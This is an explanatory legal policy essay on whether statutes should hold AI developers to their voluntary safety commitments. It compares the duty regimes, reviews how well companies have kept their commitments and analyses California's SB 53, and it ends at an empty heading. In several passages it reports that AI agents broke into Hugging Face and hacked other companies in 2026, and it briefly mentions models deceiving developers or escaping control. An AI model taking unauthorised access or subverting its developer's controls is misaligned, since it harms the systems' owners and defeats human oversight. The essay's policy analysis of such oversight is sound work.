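# Good-Faith Engagement Duties for AI Developers' Voluntary Safety Commitments

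## What is proposed, and what exists now

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have made many public promises about safety that no law required. These voluntary safety commitments include promises to test new models for dangerous abilities, to tell governments about the risks the companies discover, and to let outsiders check their work. A company can usually change or drop such a commitment at will, and the legal question is whether a statute should limit that freedom.

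One proposal, a good-faith engagement duty, would require a developer to deal honestly and seriously with a named counterpart (a regulator, an outside auditor, or representatives of its own employees) about its safety promises, but not to reach agreement. The developer could still abandon a promise, but not in silence, for a made-up reason, or after a meeting whose result it had fixed beforehand. Legislatures have written similar duties for employers and unions. No AI law in force imposes one on developers in those terms, so for now there are mostly just the voluntary promises.

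### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The first large round of voluntary commitments came in July 2023, when the Biden administration published eight from a group of leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies commit to having insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), working towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, protecting unreleased model weights (a model's trained parameters), and encouraging outsiders to find and report weaknesses. They also commit to marking AI-generated audio and images, reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do, prioritising research on societal risks, and building systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

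The eight commitments vary widely in how specific they are. An outsider can check whether a company published a report for each significant new model. The promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" is too vague for anyone to check much, so it would be hard to enforce by law.

Scope is a second weak point. Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only models more powerful overall than anything then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that launched a model only as good as GPT-4 had promised nothing specific about it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a second version from September 2023, instead set the threshold at the signing company's own most advanced model. This widened the promise for a company behind the frontier, whose next flagship was now covered, but changed little for the leader. The second version also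 loosened other parts. Companies would look for the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and would share information in a manner consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Because a company writes its own contracts, the last condition gives it some room to narrow its promise.

The White House described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Neither version contains a penalty, a procedure for withdrawal or a body that could demand an explanation. These omissions began to matter in November 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election. For *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep the pledges, on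 which their record was by then mixed. No rule obliged them to answer. Only some explicitly said that they would keep the pledges, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework that sets out how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. The framework would include thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. This is a stronger promise than anything in the 2023 list, though each company sets its own thresholds. In the leaders' declaration, which the UK government published, the governments at the summit "welcome" a statement of intent on safety science but only "note"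 the companies' commitments, which in diplomatic usage does not imply endorsement.

### The Accord

In July 2026 a large number of AI agents (systems that act through software tools with little supervision) gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models, and OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which agents had hacked other companies (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). The Trump administration responded to these breaches with a voluntary accord. It had repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

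That text is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the six executives who signed it alongside the president: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD came to the White House that day but did not sign.

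The signatories agreed to four layers of control. The partisan outlet The Western Journal, in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, quoted them almost in full. In paraphrase:

1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
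2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this, receives the reports of the internal teams and the external auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet and draw up standards and best practices.

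The third layer looks the most like regulation, but it lets each company set the standard it is audited against. The auditor must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" by the company, so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. Each company can pick its own auditor, whose reports go to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers includes publishing the findings.

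The Accord also has no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories wrote that their companies were committed to the controls whether or not anyone required them, and that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". That allows for later legislation, but they gave no date or draft for it.

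Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told AP that day that the Accord balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said in effect that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. AP also reported that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form, or had promised them before. A promise to continue an existing practice may still be useful, because it makes stopping more awkward, but continuing the practice is weak evidence that the promise changed anything.

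Two months later, on 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies, and the White House announced a timetable, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it would have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee would meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

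These dates make the Accord much easier to check, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. In the version Reuters reported, however, the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only "will aim" to have the board committee meet. A company whose committee had not met by the end of January would arguably have broken no promise.

### The Paris Call

A second text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came out between the Accord and its timetable, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France on 9 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies as signatories. The list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine of each. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the company Sakana AI. The Canadian outlet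 BetaKit noted that the text remained open to new endorsements. That could explain the added countries but not the missing company. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Of the six companies in the Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris Call.

The developers commit there to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training and internal use. The wording on outside testing is more cautious. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer whose existing practice is to admit no outside evaluators could argue that it already complies.

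Elsewhere in the Call, all the signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and evaluation by independent third parties. On paper this goes well beyond the Accord, which gives no public authority a say over the standard. In practice, the commitment has force only if an authority has established or recognised a standard. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth, Stanciuc reported, and the signatories did not agree on any shared limits on risk.

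In the Accord and the Paris Call, as in the 2023 and 2024 rounds, companies made promises to the public at large, with governments as hosts or fellow signatories, and no person or body gained the right to demand that the companies keep them.

### Process, outcome and good faith

A legislature that wanted to create such a right would first have to decide what it would entitle its holder to. It could impose an outcome duty, which legally requires a party to reach a stated result or meet a stated standard. It could also impose a process duty, which legally requires a party to take steps such as meeting, disclosing, giving reasons or responding, but leaves the result open.

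Whether a duty concerns outcome or process depends on what counts as the result. An audit is itself a procedure, and a model can pass one and still be dangerous. But if the developer promised to hire an auditor, a law that requires the hiring fixes the result, so it makes sense to call it an outcome duty. A law that requires the developer to explain itself to a regulator before deciding not to hire an auditor fixes only the process.

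Without good faith, a process duty is a formality. Good faith requires honesty about facts and reasons, and serious attention to the other side's proposals. Labour lawyers use the term "surface bargaining" for the opposite, which is pretending to negotiate with no intention of reaching agreement. The two can look alike from outside. If a company listens for three weeks and then refuses, a court has to infer from conduct and documents whether it thought hard about the proposal or had made up its mind before the first meeting.

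Under voluntarism, the law imposes no such duty and leaves the parties free to decide whether to engage and what, if anything, to agree. The term is mainly associated with British labour relations. For much of the twentieth century, British law generally did not require private employers to bargain with unions, and courts did not ordinarily enforce the agreements they reached. Otto Kahn-Freund, the leading scholar of British labour law, gave this arrangement its best-known name, "collective laissez-faire", in the 1950s.

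Kahn-Freund's "collective laissez-faire" described dealings between organised groups. The law could stay out of them because each side could hurt the other, the union by striking and the employer by locking its workers out. Both therefore had reasons to negotiate and keep their word without a judge to make them. AI developers' commitments share the laissez-faire but have little of the collective element. If Google or OpenAI fails to hire an auditor, no organised counterparty can withhold something the company needs. Customers can leave, engineers can resign and governments can threaten legislation. These pressures are real, but they are scattered, and nobody applies them as a party to the promise. So even if voluntarism worked tolerably in British industry for a time, that is weak support for relying on it here.

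A duty to engage would not necessarily do better. Supporters can say that it supplies the missing counterpart, but sceptics can reply that a regulator who may only ask questions has no equivalent of the strike, and so has nothing to bargain with. Much of the case for the duty depends on whether having to give somebody true reasons, on the record, is itself a form of pressure. Employers and unions have argued over the same point in Ireland, which shares the voluntarist tradition and has a proposal to make employers engage with unions in good faith.

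### One promise under five regimes

Suppose a developer announces in September that it will hire an external auditor by 31 December, but in December its managers decide not to. The law could treat that decision in at least five ways, listed below in rough order of strictness.

| Regime | What the developer owes | To whom | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntarism | Nothing in law | Nobody | Nothing |
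| Truthfulness duty | Not to mislead others about the promise or about whether it keeps it | The public, customers and investors, usually through an enforcement agency | Claiming that an auditor is at work when there is none |
| Publish-and-follow duty | To publish a safety framework of its own design and comply with it | The state | Hiring no auditor while the framework includes one |
| Good-faith engagement duty (a proposal for AI, not existing law) | To meet, disclose, give reasons and respond, without having to agree | A named counterpart | Dropping the auditor without engaging, or after a sham |
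| Government-set standard | To have the audit that the rule prescribes | The state | Having no audit, or one that falls short of the rule |

The Accord belongs in the first row. A signatory with no auditor on 1 January risks bad press and an irritated White House, and the Accord gives nobody a claim to take to court. (Had the same company promised the audit to a customer in a contract, the customer might well have one, but that would be an ordinary commercial obligation.)

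A truthfulness duty applies to what the developer tells people. A company that meant to hire an auditor in September and changed its mind in December has not lied, and it can stay within the law by announcing the change. It breaches the duty if it never meant to hire one, or if it keeps telling customers that outsiders check its models. It is less clear whether leaving the September announcement on its website without comment is a breach. The Federal Trade Commission already enforces a duty of this kind under American consumer law, and Baker Botts reports that the agency has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices. A known weakness of the duty is that a developer can comply by promising less, or by adding "where appropriate" to its promises.

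Under a publish-and-follow duty, such as the one in California's SB 53, the developer's obligation depends on where it made the promise. If the promise to hire an auditor is in the published framework, the developer must hire one, and being open about having changed its mind is no defence. If the promise appears only in a press release or in the Accord, failing to hire one may not breach the duty. The developer also writes the framework, so unless the statute restricts amendments, it can delete the promise in November and comply with the new version in December.

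A good-faith engagement duty would apply at that moment of deletion. The duty is only a proposal for AI, so its terms are open, but the definition implies a rough sequence. Before deciding, the developer tells its counterpart, such as a regulator, that it is thinking of dropping the auditor. It shares the relevant information, such as the fees that audit firms quoted or its worries about giving outsiders access to model weights. It sends people to the meeting who have the authority to change course. If the regulator suggests a narrower audit, a different firm or three more months, the developer must consider the suggestion and respond with its actual reasons. If it still thinks the audit is a bad idea, it can drop the audit without breaching the duty.

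A company would breach the duty by refusing to meet, withholding the quotes, citing security when the real reason was cost, or cancelling the auditor before arranging the meeting. Much would depend on the choice of counterpart. A regulator has a public mandate but may know less about the models than the company does. An audit firm knows the work but has an interest in being hired. Employees know the company from inside, though they may have no representatives whom the law could name.

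Under a government-set standard, the legislature or a regulator requires an audit and decides who is independent enough to carry it out, what it must cover and when it is due. The developer must have the audit done whether or not it promised one in its September announcement, and it can't skip the audit, even for good reasons, unless the rule provides for exceptions.

The order of the rows is debatable. A publish-and-follow duty can be stricter than an engagement duty while the framework is in force, because it compels the hiring, which an engagement duty never does. The engagement duty is stricter when the developer wants to change the framework. The regimes can also overlap. A truthfulness duty would normally still apply under each of the three stricter regimes, and a statute could let developers write their own frameworks but require them to engage with a regulator before weakening them.

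Congress could likewise act on the Accord's remark about codification in quite different ways. If it copied the third layer word for word, it would create an outcome duty, because developers would have to hire an auditor. The auditor would still measure the controls against the developer's own intentions, much as under a framework the developer designed itself. If Congress instead required signatories to justify any departure from the Accord to a regulator and respond to the regulator's counterproposals, it would create an engagement duty.

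## How far developers have kept their commitments

By their own accounts, the companies have done well. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, gathered updates from six of the seven companies that first signed the White House commitments. All six said they tested their newest systems internally and with outsiders before release. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said in September 2024 that the companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a report with each major new system. Researchers who looked for these reports found a less consistent record.

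### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The commitments contain no test of compliance, so the researchers made one by cutting the text into 30 short excerpts and turning each into a yes-or-no indicator. The commitment to secure model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it.

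The researchers gave a company 1 on an indicator if they found a public document from the company showing that it had done that part of the commitment, and 0 if they did not. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the disagreements, which it attributed partly to uneven documentation and partly to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

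The average score was 53.3%, or 16 of 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% (25 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80.0%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3% (4 indicators), but it signed only in July 2024 and so had about five months to produce evidence.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 44.6%. The first group's two extra months can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. Similarly, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety practices, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten signatories averaged 40.7%.

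The averages for the eight commitments lie even further apart.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
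| Securing model weights | 3 | 23% |

The last figure is 17% in the paper's abstract. The two figures differ only because Palantir's score is 0% in the paper's text and 100% in its score tables. On either figure, securing model weights has the lowest score of the eight commitments.

A low score for weight security is hard to interpret. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so they have few weights to guard, and describing defences in detail may help attackers. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three measures, so some disclosure is evidently possible. Scores for marking AI-generated content were high, but many companies received full scores only because they make no audio or image models. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%.

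The low score for rewarding outsiders is harder to excuse. A bug bounty (a payment for reporting a flaw) works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that runs one has good reason to publicise it. Eight companies scored zero, and the lack of public evidence is fairly good evidence that they offered no bounty for flaws in their AI systems.

In their public reporting, which Buchanan had praised, all sixteen companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Describing capabilities also helps companies sell their models.

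### The Seoul trackers and the AI Safety Index

The Seoul commitments were easier to audit because each signatory had promised to publish a safety framework by 10 February 2025, when the next summit opened in Paris. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, rated each of the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Nine days after the deadline, it reported that most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. It also credited many of the frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

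A simpler tally is available from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list by a research organisation that tests advanced models. In March 2025 it included published frameworks from nine of the original sixteen signatories, plus a draft from xAI. Meta was among the nine although it had failed the Midas Project's test, which covered each component of the promise as well as whether a framework existed. (Totals also vary because more organisations joined after the summit, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes.)

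The newest broad audit is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June 2026. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection, and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

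Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), each with a C. (The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but its table gives a C, and a C+ is worth 2.3.) Meta received a D+, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta had done worse six months earlier, when *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) listed it with DeepSeek and xAI among the companies with the lowest marks.

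These grades mainly measure good practice, whether or not anyone promised it. A company can lose marks for not running controlled trials of how much its model helps people cause harm, though neither the White House nor the Seoul text specifically requires such trials. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Anthropic's C+ therefore doesn't show what share of its promises it kept.

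The institute's indicator for the Seoul commitments deals more directly with whether companies kept their promises. Seven of the nine companies signed, and five of those have published a framework. The institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" theirs, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress two years after the summit. For Anthropic, it accepts the company's own survey answer. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and must assume that their official reports are true.

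### Vague, late, broken and rewritten promises

Developers have fallen short in four ways: some promises were too vague to test, and companies kept others late, broke them, or rewrote them unilaterally.

The main problem with the White House commitment on societal risks, which includes "protecting children", is that it is vague. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for this commitment because the company partners with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though end-to-end encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation on Meta's platforms. Another scorer could treat the same facts as a breach, and the commitment is not specific enough to settle the disagreement.

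The promise to empower trust and safety teams has the same defect. Meta did not score the point for it. Miller reported that David Evan Harris, who had worked on Meta's civic integrity and responsible AI teams until 2023, told a Senate committee that those teams no longer existed. But Meta never promised to keep any particular team, and it could say that other staff now do the work.

xAI was late in keeping its promise to publish a framework. A month after the deadline, METR's list included only a draft from the company, but the Future of Life Institute counted its framework as published by June 2026. Whether xAI has kept the whole promise even now is debatable, because the institute found no procedure at the company that connects a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, and it called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

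Mistral and Z.ai both broke the promise they made at Seoul to publish a safety framework. Almost sixteen months after the deadline, neither had published one. These are the clearest failures in any of the audits, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework.

Rewriting a commitment is harder to catch, because an auditor who reads only the current version of a framework will find nothing wrong. The Future of Life Institute could detect the changes because it has published four editions and kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous one. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. OpenAI's revised framework, for instance, allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even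 as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* summarised the four companies' Seoul commitment as a promise to hold back models that were too risky, with no exception for a company whose rivals did not do the same. On a strict reading, a developer that makes its pause depend on its competitors has rewritten its own framework and is also preparing to break the Seoul commitment. The developer could answer that it sets its own thresholds and has not yet crossed one without adequate safeguards.

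### Silence, and the missing comparison

Wang and colleagues scored public disclosure, but companies had promised to disclose their conduct under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. For the other seven, a zero can mean that the company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Amazon and Microsoft both scored zero for red-teaming by outsiders, yet both were among the six companies that told Miller they tested their systems externally. Outsiders can't tell whether the two companies kept the promise without documenting it publicly or whether their idea of external testing would not have satisfied the researchers.

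Promises to share information in confidence are even harder to audit. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum announced in February 2026 that they had done so, but it did not say which companies had shared what. There may be good security reasons for withholding those details, but without them the announcement provides almost no evidence that members kept their promises.

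A score of 1 can mislead too. OpenAI earned the point for sharing information with the government because it had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine its models. In 2026 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of serious incidents. These facts are compatible, but someone who saw only the score might assume that OpenAI had committed to warning the government about such incidents.

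The evidence is strongest for promises to publish something and weakest for promises about security and testing, where a failure could do more harm. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on what they did about each part of a commitment some months after making it. Anthropic already keeps a page that lists its commitments alongside its actions. Such reports would help outsiders see whether a company kept a promise, though the company would still be describing its own conduct.

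Better disclosure would not show whether the promises changed anything, because no one knows what the companies would have done without them. They may well have done much of it anyway. All sixteen White House signatories described their models' capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to do. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul promise cannot have caused those. Legal requirements may also have played a part. The Future of Life Institute observes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

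Two companies in the Index, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, did not sign at Seoul, and they are the nearest thing it has to a control group. Neither has published a framework, while five of the seven signatories have. This is consistent with signing making a difference, but two companies are far too few to establish that. Both are also Chinese, and Chinese developers work under different rules and disclosure habits. Z.ai, the only Chinese signatory in the Index, has not published a framework either.

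### Which failures a duty to engage could reach

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which has three conditions: others can observe what the party does, a competent body can require it to justify its conduct, and that body can impose consequences. The audits partly meet the first condition. None of the auditors can make a company explain itself, and four companies ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey. A good-faith engagement duty would meet the second condition and help further with the first. On the third, it would add consequences only for refusing to engage or engaging dishonestly.

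An engagement duty would help only modestly with a vague promise. A regulator could ask Meta what it understood by protecting children and which measures it counted towards the promise, and an honest answer would give later auditors something to test. But Meta could still choose an easy interpretation. If the duty begins only when a developer departs from a commitment, it may never begin for a commitment so vague that nobody can identify a departure, so the statute would have to let the counterpart ask at any time. An outcome duty would not fix the vagueness either, because a legislature that wanted a particular result would have to write the standard itself.

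An engagement duty is better suited to missed deadlines. Under such a duty, xAI would have had to warn the regulator that it was going to miss the February deadline, and the regulator could have proposed publishing the finished parts first. If the delay came from neglect, the prospect of that conversation might have been enough to end it. But xAI could still have chosen to wait while continuing to release models, so the law has to set the deadline where timing matters for safety.

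Mistral's failure to publish the safety framework it promised is the clearest example of the limits of a duty to engage. The duty would require the company to explain itself, so the governments that hosted the Seoul summit could at least learn why no framework had appeared. But Mistral might sincerely consider a framework pointless. The Future of Life Institute describes its leaders as consistently playing down the risks of frontier AI. A company with that view could listen to the regulator and still publish nothing. Only an outcome duty would produce a framework, and if that duty required only publication, the framework could still be poor.

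An engagement duty is most useful when a developer rewrites a promise, because it applies before the change takes effect. A regulator could propose that the developer keep its pause pledge for the most dangerous capabilities, or suspend it for a year instead of deleting it. The regulator would also have a record of each version, so outsiders would no longer have to reconstruct the changes afterwards.

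Talking to one developer may achieve little if it refuses to pause because its rivals have not agreed to. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index criticized all the developers' frameworks for not requiring developers to apply their rules strictly when competitors do not. The regulator could raise the matter with each company, but under an engagement duty each could honestly reply that it was waiting for the others. An outcome duty that bound them all would remove that reason for waiting, at least where the competitors are within the law's reach.

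## American laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks

California was the first American state to turn voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty. Under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the largest developers must publish a framework and follow it, but they decide for themselves which tests to run and how much risk to accept. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states while the country had no comprehensive federal framework.

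### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can't avoid the law by splitting its training into stages. Only a "large" frontier developer, whose group had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, needs a safety framework. Smaller ones must publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so it is unclear what a smaller one risks by ignoring these duties.

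A framework under SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping its developer's control. The framework duty therefore does not cover much of what companies promised the White House in 2023, such as protecting children and marking AI-generated images.

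The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, the security of model weights, the use of outside evaluators, and risks from models that the company uses only internally. A developer could probably cover outside evaluators by writing that it hires them when it sees fit. But it must do whatever it writes, because the statute requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework.

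A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change can therefore take effect up to a month before the public sees it or the reasons for it. The law is unclear about which version binds the developer in the meantime. A company that followed its unpublished version while telling customers that it followed the published one would at least risk breaching the ban on misleading statements.

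The duty to justify a change is a process duty, and SB 53 contains several others.

| Event | What a large developer must do | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Material change to the framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | The public |
| Release of a new or substantially modified model | Publish a report by the day of release, with summaries of the risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part | The public |
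| Internal use of its models | Send summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if the danger is imminent |
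| Internal report by a safety employee | Give monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken | The employee |

Most of these duties end once the developer sends or publishes a document. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no express power to question a developer about them or to comment on a framework before the developer changes it. A developer can also ignore objections from the public to its justifications.

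An employee's right to monthly updates on the company's investigation of their report is the closest SB 53 comes to a good-faith engagement duty, because the company has to keep answering a particular person. The right covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report anonymously if they believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The company must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter, except anyone the report accuses of wrongdoing. It does not have to discuss the problem with the employee or consider a proposed solution. An employee who merely thinks that a lawful change to the framework is unwise has no right to updates.

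A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't comply with its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Releasing one model without three promised safeguards might be one violation or three, and the statute has no rule for deciding.

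### How the legislature narrowed the bill

Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped independent audits, which would have been required from 2030, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and exempted statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Developers would send assessments of their internal models to the state in confidence, rather than publish them as an earlier version had required.

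The committee called the result "a very light-touch approach" and described it as much narrower than SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The industry was divided, though, with Anthropic supporting the bill and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposing it.

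The loss of the audits matters most for engagement. An auditor can ask why a company skipped a test, reject a poor answer and ask again. Without audits, the attorney general is the only outsider who is expected under SB 53 to check whether a developer complies, and he usually gets involved when he already suspects a breach. The smaller penalty may matter less than it appears to, because a finding that a company broke its own safety rules would hurt its reputation whatever the fine. But a $1 million fine is unlikely to make a company delay a valuable release.

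The amendments also limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, which left a gap that showed within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Wiener called the lack of coverage a mistake. Under the statute, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A purely digital break-in would have to qualify under another category, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a $1 billion threshold, or a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls.

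A month after the attack, OpenAI asked for California's SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had earlier opposed the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The request is some evidence that developers' resistance to regulation can soften after an accident, though a company under investigation also has a reason to look cooperative.

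### Good faith as a defence

Good faith appears in SB 53 mainly as an exception to its bans on misleading statements. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer must also not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive sincerely announces that every safeguard is in place without asking the staff who would know, her honesty alone is not a defence.

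An engagement duty requires good faith, whereas SB 53 treats it as an exception to the ban on misleading statements. A developer that never comments on whether it follows its framework cannot breach that ban, so it never needs the exception. If it ignores a regulator under an engagement duty, however, its silence is a breach. A court applying an engagement duty would examine the company's conduct throughout its dealings with the regulator, while under SB 53 it would ask whether the speaker believed a particular statement and had adequate grounds for it.

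The good-faith exception in SB 53 covers a developer's statements but not its conduct. A developer that releases a model without a safeguard its framework requires has failed to comply with the framework, even if it honestly misread the text. A judge could still take an honest mistake into account when setting the penalty.

The ban on misleading statements also gives some force to the duty to justify changes, because a justification is usually a statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company deletes an expensive test and publishes a justification about security when its managers were worried only about the budget, it may well have made a misleading statement. So SB 53 already requires reasons and some honesty about them, as an engagement duty would. But it requires the reasons only after the decision, and it gives nobody a right to reply to them.

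### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

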